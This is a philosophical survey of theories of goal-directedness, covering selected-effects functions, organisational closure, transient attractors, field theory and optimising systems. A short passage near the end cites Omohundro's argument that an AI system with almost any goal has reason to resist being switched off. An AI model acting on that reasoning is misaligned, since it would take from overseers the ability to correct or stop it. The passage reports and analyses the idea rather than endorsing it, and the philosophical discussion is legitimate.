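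The philosopher Larry Wright gave the view its modern form in a 1973 article. He proposed that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Similarly, he held that an animal does something for the sake of an end if doing it tends to bring about that end and the animal does it because of that tendency. Godfrey-Smith noted in *Functions* (1993) that much of the later literature refined Wright's idea, although several of the writers denied doing so.

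Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, uses the example of zebra stripes, which some biologists think ward off biting flies. If they are right, striped zebras left more offspring than plain ones because flies bit them less, and this helps to explain why zebras have stripes today. Stripes also entertain tourists, but this does not explain why zebras have them. The effects of earlier stripes explain present stripes, so nothing has to act backwards in time.

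Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, applied the idea to behaviour, words and tools as well as organs. Roughly, something has the proper function of doing F if it meets one of two conditions:

1. It is a copy of earlier things that did F, partly because of the features it shares with them, and it exists because they did F.
2. Something whose own function is to do F produced it, and normally does F, in such circumstances, by producing things like it.

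Most thermostats meet the first condition, because manufacturers keep copying the design for its ability to warm rooms. The first thermostat had no predecessors, but it could meet the second. Millikan holds that an intention has the function of bringing about what the person intends, so on her view the first thermostat got its function from its inventor's intention. The marble meets neither condition. Earlier marbles settled at the bottoms of bowls, but that is not why this marble is in its bowl.

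Nagel and others objected that William Harvey discovered what the heart is for in the seventeenth century, when nobody knew about natural selection. Karen Neander answered that the view captures what modern biologists mean by "function". Millikan offered a theoretical definition, not an account of what anyone means by the word. Her definition is like the statement that water is H₂O, which is true of the water people drank before they knew any chemistry.

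The historical view accounts well for systems that fail to reach their end state. A heating system with a broken boiler is still for keeping the room warm, because that is why people build such systems. Millikan makes the same point with a can opener that will not open a can no matter how hard one forces it.

But having a function is not enough for having a goal. As Okasha says, one can ask what a stag's antlers are for, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. The historical view therefore needs to require selection as well as plasticity and persistence, and even this combined test counts something very like the marble as goal-directed. Cells near the tip of a plant's root contain heavy grains of starch, which sink to the lowest side of the cell. If someone lays the root on its side, the grains move to the new lowest wall, and the root bends until it grows downwards again. The grains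 settle from any starting position and resettle after a disturbance, and plants have them because this helped earlier plants to grow their roots downwards. One may want to say that the root has a goal, but the grains also meet all three conditions, and they simply fall.

### Endpoints and programmes

Mayr thought that philosophers had confused having an endpoint with having a goal. In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) calls a process "teleomatic" if it reaches an end only through natural laws and outside conditions. Such a process stops when its potential runs out, as when hot iron cools, or when something blocks it, as when a stone hits the ground. A river flowing to the sea and a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl are both teleomatic. A process is "teleonomic" if it owes its goal-directedness to a programme, which Mayr describes as coded or prearranged information that controls the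 process and leads it towards a goal.

This definition is circular as it stands, because it uses the idea of a goal to explain what a programme is. Mayr says that each programme is a product of natural selection, which keeps adjusting it according to the value of the endpoint it achieves. The circularity goes away if the goal is defined as whichever endpoint selection favoured. However, Mayr also says that a programme's origin is irrelevant to its definition, and without the origin the definition is circular again.

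Mayr's notion of an "open" programme seems clear enough, though Nagel found it obscure. Mayr meant a programme that experience completes. A newly hatched gosling, for instance, has an inborn tendency to follow a parent, but experience determines which object it treats as the parent. Nagel also argued that if predictable behaviour shows the presence of a programme, radioactive decay must have one too. Mayr replied that on this reasoning a falling stone that kills someone would have a programme to kill. He added that every lump of uranium decays by the same laws, whereas programmes are highly specific and often unique.

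According to Okasha, Nagel argued that Mayr could not exclude automatic processes without also excluding clocks, which Mayr wanted to include. By 1992 Mayr had decided that artefacts were only analogues of teleonomic systems. This answers the objection, but it also implies that a thermostat has no goal, whereas on Millikan's version it does. It also conflicts with Mayr's claim that the programmes of computing and of biology are strictly equivalent, since a digital thermostat runs a computer programme.

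### The knee jerk and the blink

Nagel gave the knee jerk as an example of a programmed process without a goal. Mayr replied that some reflexes, such as closing the eyelid when something threatens the eye, are certainly teleonomic, but he doubted that the knee jerk was. It seemed to him an irrelevant property of certain nerves, like the sounds a heart makes, and he hoped that a neurophysiologist would one day look into it.

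Both men seem to have misjudged the knee-jerk reflex. When a doctor's hammer strikes the tendon below the kneecap, it stretches the thigh muscle, which then contracts, and the leg kicks because it is hanging free. The same muscle stretches when a standing person's knee starts to buckle, and the contraction helps to straighten the leg. Sense organs in the muscle register the stretch and the contraction reduces it, so this is negative feedback. In a standing person the reflex therefore has some of the persistence that Nagel thought it lacked, and it very probably exists because it kept our ancestors on their feet.

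That answers Nagel, but it will disappoint anyone who hoped that selection would explain desire. The blink exists because it protected the eyes of earlier animals, so on the historical view its end is to protect the eye. A person who puts on goggles has the same end. Selection therefore distinguishes both cases from the marble, but it doesn't distinguish the reflex from the desire.

Learning by reward gives the same result, and so would training a neural network, if that counts as selection. Garson treats such learning as a kind of selection, so on his theory a rat's lever-pressing has the function of getting food whether the rat presses to get it or out of habit. Mayr did not expect selection to distinguish these two cases. Okasha reports that Mayr kept a separate category of "purposive" behaviour for animals that represent a goal in their minds and act to attain it.

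### Plankton that follow the light

An animal's behaviour can also have been selected for a different end from the one it tracks. Wright's example was freshwater plankton that change their depth over the course of a day. He said their goal was to keep the light around them roughly constant, as experiments with lamps could show, while the function of the behaviour was to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha corrects the biology, saying that light is the main cue but that the behaviour probably spread because it helped plankton avoid predators.

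The correction weakens the example. Dim water itself protects plankton, because fish that hunt by sight have trouble finding them there. Okasha points out that if a behaviour has a result that leads to another result that aids survival, the first result aids survival too. Staying in dim light would then be a function of the behaviour as well as its goal.

Some bacteria that swim along the Earth's magnetic field show the difference between the two more clearly. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards towards the north, so bacteria that swim north along it move away from the surface, where there is more oxygen than they can tolerate. The direction of the field does not itself benefit them. If an experimenter reverses the field with a magnet, they swim up into water that may kill them.

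On the historical view, these bacteria are failing to reach their end, as a missile does when a decoy draws it away. That description is reasonable, but it would not have helped anyone predict which way the bacteria would swim. Predicting that requires knowing what they follow as they swim, and their evolutionary history shows only what following it used to achieve.

### Rocks on a beach

How much the historical view excludes depends on what counts as selection. Millikan's first condition requires copying, a restriction that Garson argues is arbitrary. One of his examples comes from experiments on kittens in the 1960s. If a kitten has one eye covered from birth, after a few months most cells in its visual cortex respond only to the other eye, and they stay that way after the cover comes off. If both eyes are covered, the cells can still respond to either eye, so disuse alone cannot explain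 the first result. Connections from the open eye must displace those from the covered one.

Connections in the brain do not reproduce, but some last while others disappear. Carrying visual information explains why a connection that lasted is there, just as deterring flies explains why zebras have stripes. Garson therefore counts as a function any activity that contributed to a thing's differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. Differential retention means that some things last longer than others because of a difference between them.

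Nobody thinks a rock on a beach has malfunctioned when the sea wears it down. Yet hard rocks outlast soft ones, so resisting erosion would seem to be the function of hardness. Garson answered that scattered rocks are not a population, because how fast one erodes doesn't affect the others. Neander then asked him about a pile in which the waves rub the rocks together and the hard ones grind down the soft.

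To exclude the pile, Garson borrowed a measure called linkage from the philosopher John Matthewson. It is the number of pairs in a group that affect each other's survival, divided by the number of possible pairs. In a flat pyramid with rows of four, three, two and one, 18 pairs of rocks touch out of a possible

10 × 9 / 2 = 45,

so the linkage is 0.4. Garson suggested that a population might need a figure well above 0.5. But the measure favours small piles. Without the bottom row, 9 pairs touch out of 15, and the linkage is 0.6. Three rocks that all touch one another have a linkage of 1, the highest possible, and their hardness no more has a purpose than it did in the larger pile.

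Other critics raised the cases of rocks that smash into one another as they roll down a mountain, or that spend a long time in a rock tumbler. In 2024 Garson accepted that linkage could not exclude these cases, and he changed the definition to require that members of a population affect one another's prospects through their use of shared resources, as animals do when they drink from the same pool. He built on a suggestion by Peter Schulte, who observed that a hard rock gains nothing by wearing down a soft one.

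A tray of marbles illustrates a remaining problem. Suppose the tray has twenty small bowls, each with room for one marble, and someone puts forty marbles on it and shakes it. Marbles outside the bowls roll off the edge. Heavy marbles tend to knock light ones out of the bowls and roll back to the bottom when hit, so after a while most of those left are heavy. They are still on the tray because they returned to the bottoms of their bowls, and each kept other marbles out, much as one connection in the brain excludes competing ones. If a bowl is a common resource, then on Garson's view returning to the bottom has become a function of these marbles. Garson could reply that a marble does not *use* a bowl, but he would have to explain what using something is without relying on purposes.

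Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks*, opposes Garson's generalisation. Brandon Conley argues that Millikan's second condition already covers the kitten, because a brain mechanism whose function is to shape useful connections produced the ones that survived. Going back to requiring copying would exclude the rocks and the tray of marbles, but not the ball bearings in a machine that the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner had already described. By an accident of the machine's design, smooth bearings are more likely than rough ones to fall into gaps, and the machine copies any bearing that does. Before long most of the bearings are smooth, and they exist because earlier ones came to rest in gaps.

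Garson hoped that his requirement of a population would exclude these bearings too. Without a requirement like this, a ball can have a selection history even on the stricter version of the view. So the historical view excludes the ordinary marble because of its past, even though a marble with the right past would roll in exactly the same way.

### The accidental duplicate

One can also imagine an organism without a history of selection. Millikan describes scattered molecules that come together by chance to form an exact double of the reader. On her definition, the double's heart does not have the function of pumping blood, and scratching an itch has no function for the double either. The best-known example is Donald Davidson's Swampman, which forms when lightning strikes a tree in a swamp.

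If the double is a falcon, it will dive at a pigeon and turn when the pigeon turns. On Nagel's system-property view, it has the same goal as the original because its parts have the same organisation. It also has that goal under the condition that requires a sensor and a separate supply of energy. Millikan admits that many people find it obvious that the double shares the original's goal, and think that any respectable theory should imply this.

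Millikan replies that the double is like fool's gold, which can deceive people who know what "gold" means. She says present organisation is a sign of purpose, as red litmus paper is a sign of acid, but is not purpose itself. She adds that nothing in the real world has complicated feedback mechanisms without also having the right kind of history. The reactors in Gabon are close to an exception, although a defender could say that their feedback was too simple to count. In any case, her argument does not depend entirely on how unlikely a double is.

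The comparison with gold is poor, because fool's gold is much lighter than gold of the same size, whereas no test could tell the double from the original. Garson has better examples of properties that depend on the past, such as being someone's sibling or being a volcanic mountain. An exact double of a woman's sister would not be her sister. The dispute is then over whether having a goal also depends on the past.

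The historical answer has an advantage when applied to functions. If the original falcon had a diseased heart that could barely pump, so would its double, and it is hard to explain why either heart counts as failing if all that matters is what a heart can do now. The falcon's history supplies a standard for the original's heart, but the double has no such history, so no standard applies to its heart.

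Goals are different, because people use them to explain and predict what an animal will do next. "It is after the pigeon" predicts the double's turns just as well as the original's, and the same kinds of events in nerves and muscles cause the turns in both birds. Millikan could answer that selection explains why the original has a body that can hunt, while only chance explains why the double has one. This is true, but it concerns how each bird became able to hunt, not what it is doing in mid-dive.

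The double falcon would also soon have a history. On Garson's theory, its brain would acquire functions as soon as one neural connection outlasted competing ones because of something that connection did. If goals depended on such a history, the falcon could dive at a pigeon on its first day without any goal, and a week later make the same dive in order to catch one.

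## The view that the end state must serve the system itself

On one view of goals, a system is directed at an end only if reaching the end is good for something or, on a stricter version, good for the system itself. The marble has no goal on this view because nothing is better off when it settles at the bottom of the bowl. A falcon that formed by chance a minute ago has no ancestors, but it needs food and the pigeon would feed it, and on this view that need matters more than any history.

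### A marble that helps a creature to balance

Bedau defended the less strict version after concluding that none of his structural conditions, S1 to S6, correctly separated systems with goals from equilibrium systems without them. He pointed out that a woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker and a Watt governor benefits the people who use the engine, while water can run downhill without benefiting anyone. To test whether benefit makes the difference, he gave the marble a use without changing its mechanics.

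In his first case, a creature has an organ of balance made of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, and it keeps its balance if the object stays at the bottom. In his second, people put a marble and bowl on a surface and watch the marble to find out how steady the surface is. In both cases the marble moves exactly as before, but it now has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system, either the creature's sense of balance or the people with their instrument. The first case resembles the balance organs of many shrimps, which are small chambers in the head where grains of sand rest on sensory hairs and shift when the animal tilts.

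One might object that the goal comes from the complexity of the creature and the people, not from the benefit. Bedau replies that a solar system with many planets, moons and rings can contain a simple equilibrium system, and neither has a goal. This shows that complicated surroundings are not enough to give a system a goal. But the creature also has an organ that registers a tilt and muscles that use a supply of energy to correct it, so it meets the structural condition that all of Bedau's pendulums failed.

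A fairer test would keep the sensor and the muscles but remove the benefit. Suppose a walking machine balances by means of a marble in a bowl, and it is still walking round an abandoned mine long after its makers have died. Nobody gains anything when it recovers from a stumble, but it seems to be trying to stay upright just as it did before. Bedau partly answers this in a note, where he allows that a goal-directed system need not be of value if a suitable person believed or intended that it would be. The makers did intend this, but then the machine has its goal because of what they planned, whether or not anything benefits.

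According to the same note, benefit is necessary for a goal but not sufficient. A rocking boulder that always rolls back into its hollow may shelter a fern from the wind. The fern then benefits, but sheltering it is not the boulder's goal, because a goal also requires a connection between the benefit and the behaviour.

### What makes something good for a plant

Bedau breaks the claim that X is good for Y into three parts:

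1. Y is the kind of thing that has interests, or a good of its own.
2. Y's good does not depend on any value that a third party places on Y.
3. X promotes Y's interests or is part of them.

Water is good for a plant in this sense. The plant presumably has no attitude to water, but water makes it healthier, whether or not a gardener cares. The vortex that forms when a bath drains also needs water, since it disappears when the water runs out. But the water is not good for the vortex, because a vortex has no interests and cannot be better or worse off. So "good for Y" has to mean more than "keeps Y going". Bedau says we would need a theory of value to explain why plants have interests and vortices do not, and he does not offer one.

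Several philosophers and biologists have tried to fill this gap by looking at how living things are organised. They all hold that an organism, unlike a rock, has to work to keep existing, and that its interests come from this work. On this view, the benefit and the behaviour are connected in a way that the boulder and the fern are not, because the behaviour sustains the organism that produces it.

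### The candle flame

A candle flame is an obvious difficulty for this view, because it also maintains the conditions for the combustion that produces it. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) describe how the flame vaporises wax, keeps the temperature high enough for combustion, and sets up a current of air that brings oxygen and removes waste gases.

A rough model shows how this differs from a marble in a bowl. Let T be the temperature of the burning zone in a room at 20 degrees, and let

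dT/dt = −(T − 20) + 1000u,

where u is 1 while T is above 400 and 0 otherwise. If a draught cools the flame to 600 degrees, it recovers to 1,020. If a stronger draught cools it to 350, combustion stops and the wick cools to 20. The candle therefore has two attractors, one with a flame and one without. A marble remains a marble wherever it comes to rest, but there is no flame at 20 degrees.

Mossio and colleagues use this difference to pick out goals. They hold that the goal states of a self-maintaining system are the stable states through which it can exist, so burning counts as a goal state but cooling to 20 degrees does not. They call the circular relation between the flame and combustion "organisational closure". They accept that this closure gives a flame a goal and a norm, because the flame must behave in a certain way or cease to exist.

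Mossio and colleagues deny that the flame's parts have functions. The heart has the function of pumping blood because it helps to maintain the organism, the organism produces and maintains it, and the organism has distinct parts that contribute in different ways. A flame fails the third condition because all its chemical ingredients contribute to a single pattern. This may be right about functions, but it still leaves the flame with a goal. Whirlwinds and hurricanes, which Mossio and colleagues also count as self-maintaining, are left with goals too, although a whirlwind no more obviously has interests than the vortex in a bath does.

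In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) set a stricter requirement, that closure must involve a network of constraints that depend on one another. A constraint is something that steers a process without being changed by it over the time in question, as a pipe steers water or an enzyme speeds up a reaction. A cell's membrane, for example, keeps its enzymes together, and some of those enzymes help to build the membrane. A flame that acts as a single constraint has no such network, although Mossio and Bich admit that the status of such simple systems remains controversial. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio developed this version of closure at length in *Biological Autonomy* (2015).

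But the number of constraints in a candle depends on how detailed the description is. The flame's heat melts a pool of wax round the wick, the pool feeds the flame, and the rising air keeps the flame supplied with oxygen. Combustion hardly changes the pool over a few seconds, so the pool seems to qualify as a constraint. Since the pool would harden without the flame, and the flame would go out without the pool, the candle on this description has a small network of its own.

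García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, raises a related objection to theories of this family, which go back to Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's idea of autopoiesis, or self-production. He argues that autocatalysis, in which the products of a reaction speed up that same reaction, has the defining features of autopoiesis without having any goal. Take two substances in a pond, each of which speeds up the formation of the other. Let x and y be their amounts, let both break down at a rate of 1, and let p be the rate at which each produces the other:

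dx/dt = py − x and dy/dt = px − y.

Adding the two equations gives

d(x + y)/dt = (p − 1)(x + y).

The pair grows if there is enough raw material to keep p above 1, and dwindles if p drops below 1. Each substance is a distinct constraint that exists because of the other, so the pair meets both the looser condition and the stricter one. Still, hardly anyone would say that the pair is aiming to survive.

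### Responding to danger

When p falls, nothing in the pond responds, and the two substances go on as before and disappear. Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-production alone settles only whether a system is alive, not whether it is doing well or badly. He proposed adding "adaptivity". An adaptive system registers whether it is moving towards the limits of what it can survive, and acts to reverse that movement before it reaches them.

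A gut bacterium does this when it swims. It compares the current concentration of a nutrient with the concentration a few seconds earlier, and changes direction more often if the level is falling, even if it is not yet starving. A weakening flame does the opposite, since less heat vaporises less wax, and burning less wax produces less heat. Requiring adaptivity therefore excludes both the flame and the pond.

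Adaptivity is similar to negative feedback, but with the limits of survival in place of a set point chosen by someone else. A thermostat has the feedback but fails the rest of the condition, because the room can freeze without harming the thermostat. In *Organisational teleology 2.0*, Bich (2024) moves the organisational account in the same direction. He considers closure too narrow because it concentrates on how living things produce and replace their parts, and he instead bases purpose on their ability to maintain themselves by controlling their internal processes and behaviour.

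*Desire homuncularism* draws on the work of Terrence Deacon, who excludes the flame in a different way. A flame burns as fast as its supplies allow, and so goes out sooner. Deacon looks for two processes that would each run down alone but that limit each other. In his model case, the autogen, one process is a set of catalysts that promote one another's formation. The other is the assembly of a shell from molecules the catalysts release as a by-product. The shell encloses the catalysts before they drift apart, and the reaction stops. If the shell breaks where raw material is plentiful, the reaction starts again and builds a new one.

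An autogen is like the pair in the pond with a container added. The container matters because it preserves what the system needs to start again. But a closed autogen does nothing until something breaks it, and it does not register or avoid danger. Deacon offers it only as the first step towards wanting, and the argument depends on whether the later steps add only more of what the autogen already has.

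### Goals that come to an end

Survival is a very general goal, and most behaviour has a narrower one. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama try to connect the two. They begin with the idea that a goal is an attractor, but point out that this alone would make any state a system ended up in its goal. The system could then never fail, and the main goal of every animal would be to die. The candle has the same problem, because its wax eventually runs out and from then on its only attractor is at 20 degrees.

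A second difficulty is that goals go away once they are satisfied. The bottom of a bowl attracts a marble just as strongly after the marble has been there, whereas a person who has had a drink turns to something else. Barandiaran and Rama therefore treat goals as transient attractors, which form, guide behaviour for a while and dissolve. They compare this with a ball on an elastic blanket. The ball changes the slopes as it rolls, and clamps or stakes can reshape the surface from outside. In their view, agency lies in how the whole system shapes the surface and keeps a hollow in place until the ball reaches it, so the ball should not be mistaken for the agent. The hollow can guide behaviour even if nothing can reach it, as when a bird flies to a breeding ground that a changed climate has ruined.

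They set three requirements for behaviour with a goal:

1. Initiation. The behaviour starts, perhaps gradually, in relation to the goal. A person who comes across a 50-euro note was not walking down the street in order to find it, but does bend down in order to pick it up.
2. Adjustment. The agent compensates for disturbances and can switch to other means if something blocks the way.
3. Meaningful termination. Success frees the agent for another goal, and failure has consequences. The agent tries again, changes its method, or gives up and turns to something else that makes sense for it.

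The second requirement combines persistence and means-variability, so only the first and third add anything new. A flame never completes one thing and then moves on. A faulty washing machine that runs the same programme over and over fails the third requirement, as does a person who keeps checking a locked door without any new information.

The third requirement also allows for mistakes. In an experiment by the psychologist Jean Piaget, an adult repeatedly hides a toy at place A while an infant of 8 to 12 months watches, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B in full view. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant often reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama explain the error as a conflict between the habit of reaching for A and the goal of getting the toy. If the infant were only repeating a habit, finding A empty should make no difference to it. But infants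 look at the people around them more just after a failed search, and some psychologists told Barandiaran and Rama that infants sometimes go straight on to B. Going on to B would be the best evidence that the toy was the goal, but Barandiaran and Rama found little published on it.

This distinguishes reflex from desire better than benefit does. A blink benefits the person who blinks, so on Bedau's test it is as good a candidate for goal-directed behavior as putting on goggles. But when a blink fails to keep out a puff of dust, the failure changes nothing, and the next puff causes another blink.

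However, a robot could pass the same tests. It could look for the toy at A, find it missing, look at B, and then go on to a different task. Barandiaran and Rama answer that a robot that stops when its task is complete may only have followed instructions and be indifferent to the result. They argue that success counts only if the action belongs to a network of activities that the agent depends on to remain what it is. The three requirements alone therefore do not separate an agent from a well-made machine, and the deciding condition is again self-maintenance.

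### Salmon, stone-skimming and torpedoes

Pacific salmon swim up their home stream, spawn and die. A female octopus stops eating while she guards her eggs, and dies soon after they hatch. These are some of the clearest examples of goal-directed behaviour in nature, but the behaviour does not help the animals maintain themselves.

Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, answer a general form of this objection, which concerns any trait that serves reproduction. They argue that such a trait helps maintain a biological organisation in the same way the heart does, because the organisation continues from parent to offspring. A defender can say that when a worker bee stings an intruder and dies without offspring, the sting helps maintain the colony. Mossio and Bich concede that systems larger than an organism, such as ecosystems, might have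 closure too.

The reply works better for functions than for goals. It explains what a salmon's urge to swim upstream is for, but the system that benefits is a line of salmon, while the system that steers around rocks and leaps falls is a single fish. If the end only has to serve something the fish belongs to, the view no longer requires the end to serve the system itself. It is also much closer to the historical view, since what keeps a line of salmon going is much the same as what selection favours.

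People also pursue ends that have nothing to do with survival. Barandiaran and Rama describe a guest at a party who wants ginger ale in a particular glass. She tries the refrigerator, the pantry, a shop and finally a café, and then searches the kitchen for the glass, though tap water would have kept her alive. They reply that an agent maintains a way of behaving as well as a body. A habit strengthens itself each time someone acts on it. A single habit is more like a parasite than an agent, but a large web of interdependent habits makes up an identity. Getting the ginger ale helps to sustain the guest's identity.

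This account is plausible for ginger ale, but less so for a woman who picks up a flat stone on a beach, tries to skim it as far as a rock, adjusts her throw after each miss and never thinks of it again. She clearly has a goal, but it is hard to see what part of her identity would have suffered if she had walked on. One could say that she was maintaining her playfulness. But if anything she might try to do counts as part of her identity, the requirement excludes nothing, and we have to know her goals before we can say what her identity is.

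Artefacts present the opposite problem, because the strict view excludes thermostats, governors and homing torpedoes, which do not maintain themselves. Nahas traces the usual reply to an old distinction between extrinsic purpose, which a knife gets from its maker or user, and intrinsic purpose, which comes from an organism's own activity. Barandiaran and Rama likewise say that artefacts may be directed towards goals that people set for them but are not purposeful in their own right.

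That suits a thermostat in a house, because the householder wants the room at 20 degrees, but not a torpedo that loses its target, picks up the sound of the ship that fired it and turns back. Nobody wanted this, and it benefits neither the crew nor the torpedo. Yet the captain should assume that the torpedo is now pursuing his own ship. His prediction depends on how the torpedo's parts work, and relying on the maker's purpose would have misled him.

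### Whether "good for" explains anything

The value view explains a thing's goals by what is good for it, which might seem just as puzzling. Many philosophers since Aristotle have held that a thing's good depends on its natural end. If they are right, the explanation is circular.

Bedau answers that his view of goals is circular only when combined with that particular view of value, and there are many others. Even if the two notions do depend on each other, he thinks the connection is informative, because people can grasp either notion without noticing the other. He adds that the goodness in question is not ethical. Water is good for a plant if it makes the plant healthier, which a botanist can test.

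This is a fair defence of his own project, since he had given up on defining goals without mentioning value. It would not have satisfied Nagel, who wanted a definition in the terms of physics. The organisational accounts are meant to meet both demands by replacing "good for the system" with "helps to keep the system in existence", which we can check without mentioning value.

But they then need a reason to treat continued existence as good. A snowfield reflects most of the sunlight that hits it, which helps keep it cold, but nobody thinks it has failed when it thaws. A defender can say that snow does not rebuild itself and that the flame does not respond to danger. These additions help the accounts pick out the things we already believe have interests, but they don't explain why a condition for lasting should also be a standard for doing well.

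### Software that does not maintain itself

Most software does not build or repair anything it runs on, so on the strict view a program such as AlphaGo has no goal of its own, however well it plays. *Desire homuncularism* supports a similar conclusion because such programs seem to have no "skin in the game". But it allows that a nonliving system, including a machine, could care about something if its parts sustained one another in the right way.

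The best argument for this verdict is that winning makes no difference to the program, whereas a falcon that keeps missing pigeons starves. The program's file is the same after a thousand losses as after a thousand wins, unless someone retrains it. Engineers supply the electricity and replace broken disks whether it wins or loses, and they can stop the program for a year and resume it exactly where it stopped.

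The best argument against it uses two copies of the program. One must pay for its electricity out of prize money, and it enters more tournaments when its balance is low. If the money runs out, a clerk deletes that copy. The other runs free of charge. In any given position, both examine the same lines of play and choose the same move. If the first sacrifices a group of stones to win the game, so does the second. Dependence on prize money explains why the first copy enters tournaments, but it doesn't help explain its moves on the board.

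A defender might say that winning matters only to the first copy. That is relevant to whether a program can be better or worse off, and *Desire homuncularism* connects real caring with moral standing for this reason. But what the program's moves are directed at is a separate question, and the two copies suggest that self-maintenance doesn't help answer it.

Requiring the end state to serve the system itself may still not be enough. Some malicious software runs as two processes, each of which restarts the other if someone stops it. The processes keep each other running and, unlike a flame, respond to threats. A strict defender of the view can object that the pair does not make the computer it runs on. But an animal does not make its oxygen either, so the defender has to say how much a system must produce of what it depends on.

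*Desire homuncularism* also suggests that an AI system indifferent to its goals would be more like a tool and easier to shut down safely, while one with something at stake would be more likely to resist. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, because it can't bring about the outcome after being switched off. To have this reason, the system only needs to represent an outcome and work out what would prevent it, so it could resist being shut down even if survival did it no good.

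## The view that the ball is goal-directed to a small degree

A few writers reject the third premise of the liberality objection and say that the ball in the bowl is goal-directed, but only to a very small degree. On this view, goal-directedness is something like temperature. Ice has a temperature, though a much lower one than a hot stove.

### Reasons to accept the ball

One reason for this view is that the conditions philosophers have added to plasticity and persistence to exclude the ball tend either to admit something just as lifeless or to exclude something as purposeful as a salmon. On its own this is weak evidence, because philosophers have also failed to define knowledge, and few conclude from that failure that stones have a small degree of knowledge.

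Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, gives a more direct argument. Falling rocks looked purposeful before Newton, as Nagel also noted, so perhaps the ball seems to lack a goal only because we can explain its movements so easily. If someone discovered a law that predicted almost perfectly how microbes swim towards food, microbes would look more like falling rocks, but their behaviour would not change, and so neither would their goal-directedness.

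The argument works against Nagel's proposal to judge independence by the laws we happen to know, but it gives less support to the claim that the ball is goal-directed. Even if explaining a goal-directed thing leaves its goal in place, some of the things we have explained may never have had goals. Many philosophers who deny that the ball has a goal still grant one to the thermostat, which heating engineers understand completely, so ease of explanation can't be their main reason for excluding the ball.

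A third argument uses a gradual series of cases. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) imagines a ball in a valley together with a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. Without the robot, a barrier would stop the ball, but the robot lifts it over. We can imagine many machines between the ball alone and the ball with a robot, such as a motor that shakes the valley whenever the ball stops short. It is hard to pick the machine at which a goal first appears, which is a good reason to think that goal-directedness comes in degrees. But a gradual series can start from zero, as when an empty jar is filled drop by drop, so this argument does not show that the ball alone is goal-directed to a small degree.

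### Fields that direct what moves inside them

Field theory, which the biologist Daniel McShea proposed in 2012, gives a reason to class the ball with the falcon. *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness* (McShea, 2023) describes a goal-directed system as a small entity that moves inside a larger field that directs it. A field is any physical structure that acts over a wide area and changes slowly compared with the entity. The food gradient is a field for a bacterium, and the sound of a ship is one for a torpedo. Because the field is present wherever the entity is likely to go, it can direct the entity from many starting points and redirect it after a knock. A billiard ball that hits another is not a field, because it acts only where the two touch.

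The theory deals with two old difficulties. It does not require anything in the future to cause the entity's movement, because the field is there while the entity moves. It also accounts for the growth of a tadpole, in which no obvious part registers the distance from being a frog. Chemical gradients across an embryo direct what each region becomes, and they count as fields because they are larger than the regions they direct.

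McShea's claim is about how all known goal-directed systems are built. He does not offer it as a definition, and he allows that other designs are possible. A car could carry a complete list of every turn of the wheel between two towns, but the first small error would put it permanently off course. His theory treats plasticity and persistence only as typical signs of a goal, so the ball does not refute it, and McShea is content to call the ball goal-directed "at least to some degree". In Babcock's more detailed account, gravity is the field, the curve of the bowl sends the ball up, down and sideways, and the ball is teleological, but "just barely". Babcock also argues that the evolution of minerals has both goals and functions.

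Some of the theory's other cases are harder to accept than the ball. If someone moves a helium balloon three metres across a room, each atom inside ends up, on average, three metres further on, wherever in the balloon it started. McShea counts the balloon's wall as a field that directs the atoms. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, use the same balloon to explain what they call freedom. An atom can go anywhere inside the balloon, though the balloon limits where it can be in the room. They think goals require some such freedom, because a lion that always caught the gazelle would have no need to try. That seems wrong about trying, since a woman who has never failed to tie her shoes still means to tie them.

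McShea's own example of the sea turtle raises a more serious problem. Hatchlings seem to imprint on the Earth's magnetic field at the beach where they are born, and adults use the field to return there to breed. McShea holds that the field supplies all the information about where the beach lies and the turtle's brain supplies none. But if two turtles from different beaches meet at the same spot in the ocean, one may swim north and the other south in the same field, because they have stored different imprints. *Field goals* tests for a field by asking whether the behaviour could be explained without one. By this test, the turtle's return depends on a field, but it depends just as much on the imprint.

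McShea accepts that a field's effect depends on the entity it acts on, since a restaurant's neon sign attracts diners and keeps coyotes away. If so, the turtle's goal depends on the turtle as well as the field, and the ball contains nothing like the turtle's imprint. An opponent can therefore argue that the turtle and the ball differ in kind rather than degree.

### Attractors far from equilibrium

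Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, also builds on plasticity and persistence but does not count the ball as goal-directed. He identifies a goal with a "far-from-equilibrium attractor". A system is far from equilibrium if it needs a continuing flow of energy or matter to stay as it is and has to use some of that flow to compensate for disturbances. A room heated to 20 degrees on a cold day qualifies. A ball at rest needs no such flow, so the bottom of the bowl is an attractor but not a goal. According to McShea, Heylighen also requires some autonomy or agency, which may exclude candle flames. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, look for the origin of such systems in networks of chemical reactions. They set aside simple sets of mutually supporting reactions as too unstable and too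 dependent on their surroundings.

Flint makes no such demand. He calls something an optimising system if it tends to move from anywhere in a broad basin of states to a small target set, and keeps this tendency when disturbed. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It starts from an estimate x and repeatedly replaces it with

x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2).

Near the answer, each step removes about 1.6 per cent of the remaining error. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program runs, the next steps correct the change, much as the slope corrects a push to the ball. A negative starting number leads to minus the square root of two, so this basin has a rim at zero, contrary to Flint's statement that any starting number will do.

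On Flint's definition, the ball in a valley is a weak optimising system. It tolerates changes to its position and velocity, but if someone turned it into a cube it would stop rolling. Flint does not conclude that the ball is goal-directed. He treats goal-directed agents as a smaller class of optimising systems that excludes even trees. This compromise is attractive because it names the ball's behaviour without settling whether the ball has a goal. However, his example of a goal-directed agent is a robot "with the goal of" moving a ball, so he takes the notion of a goal for granted.

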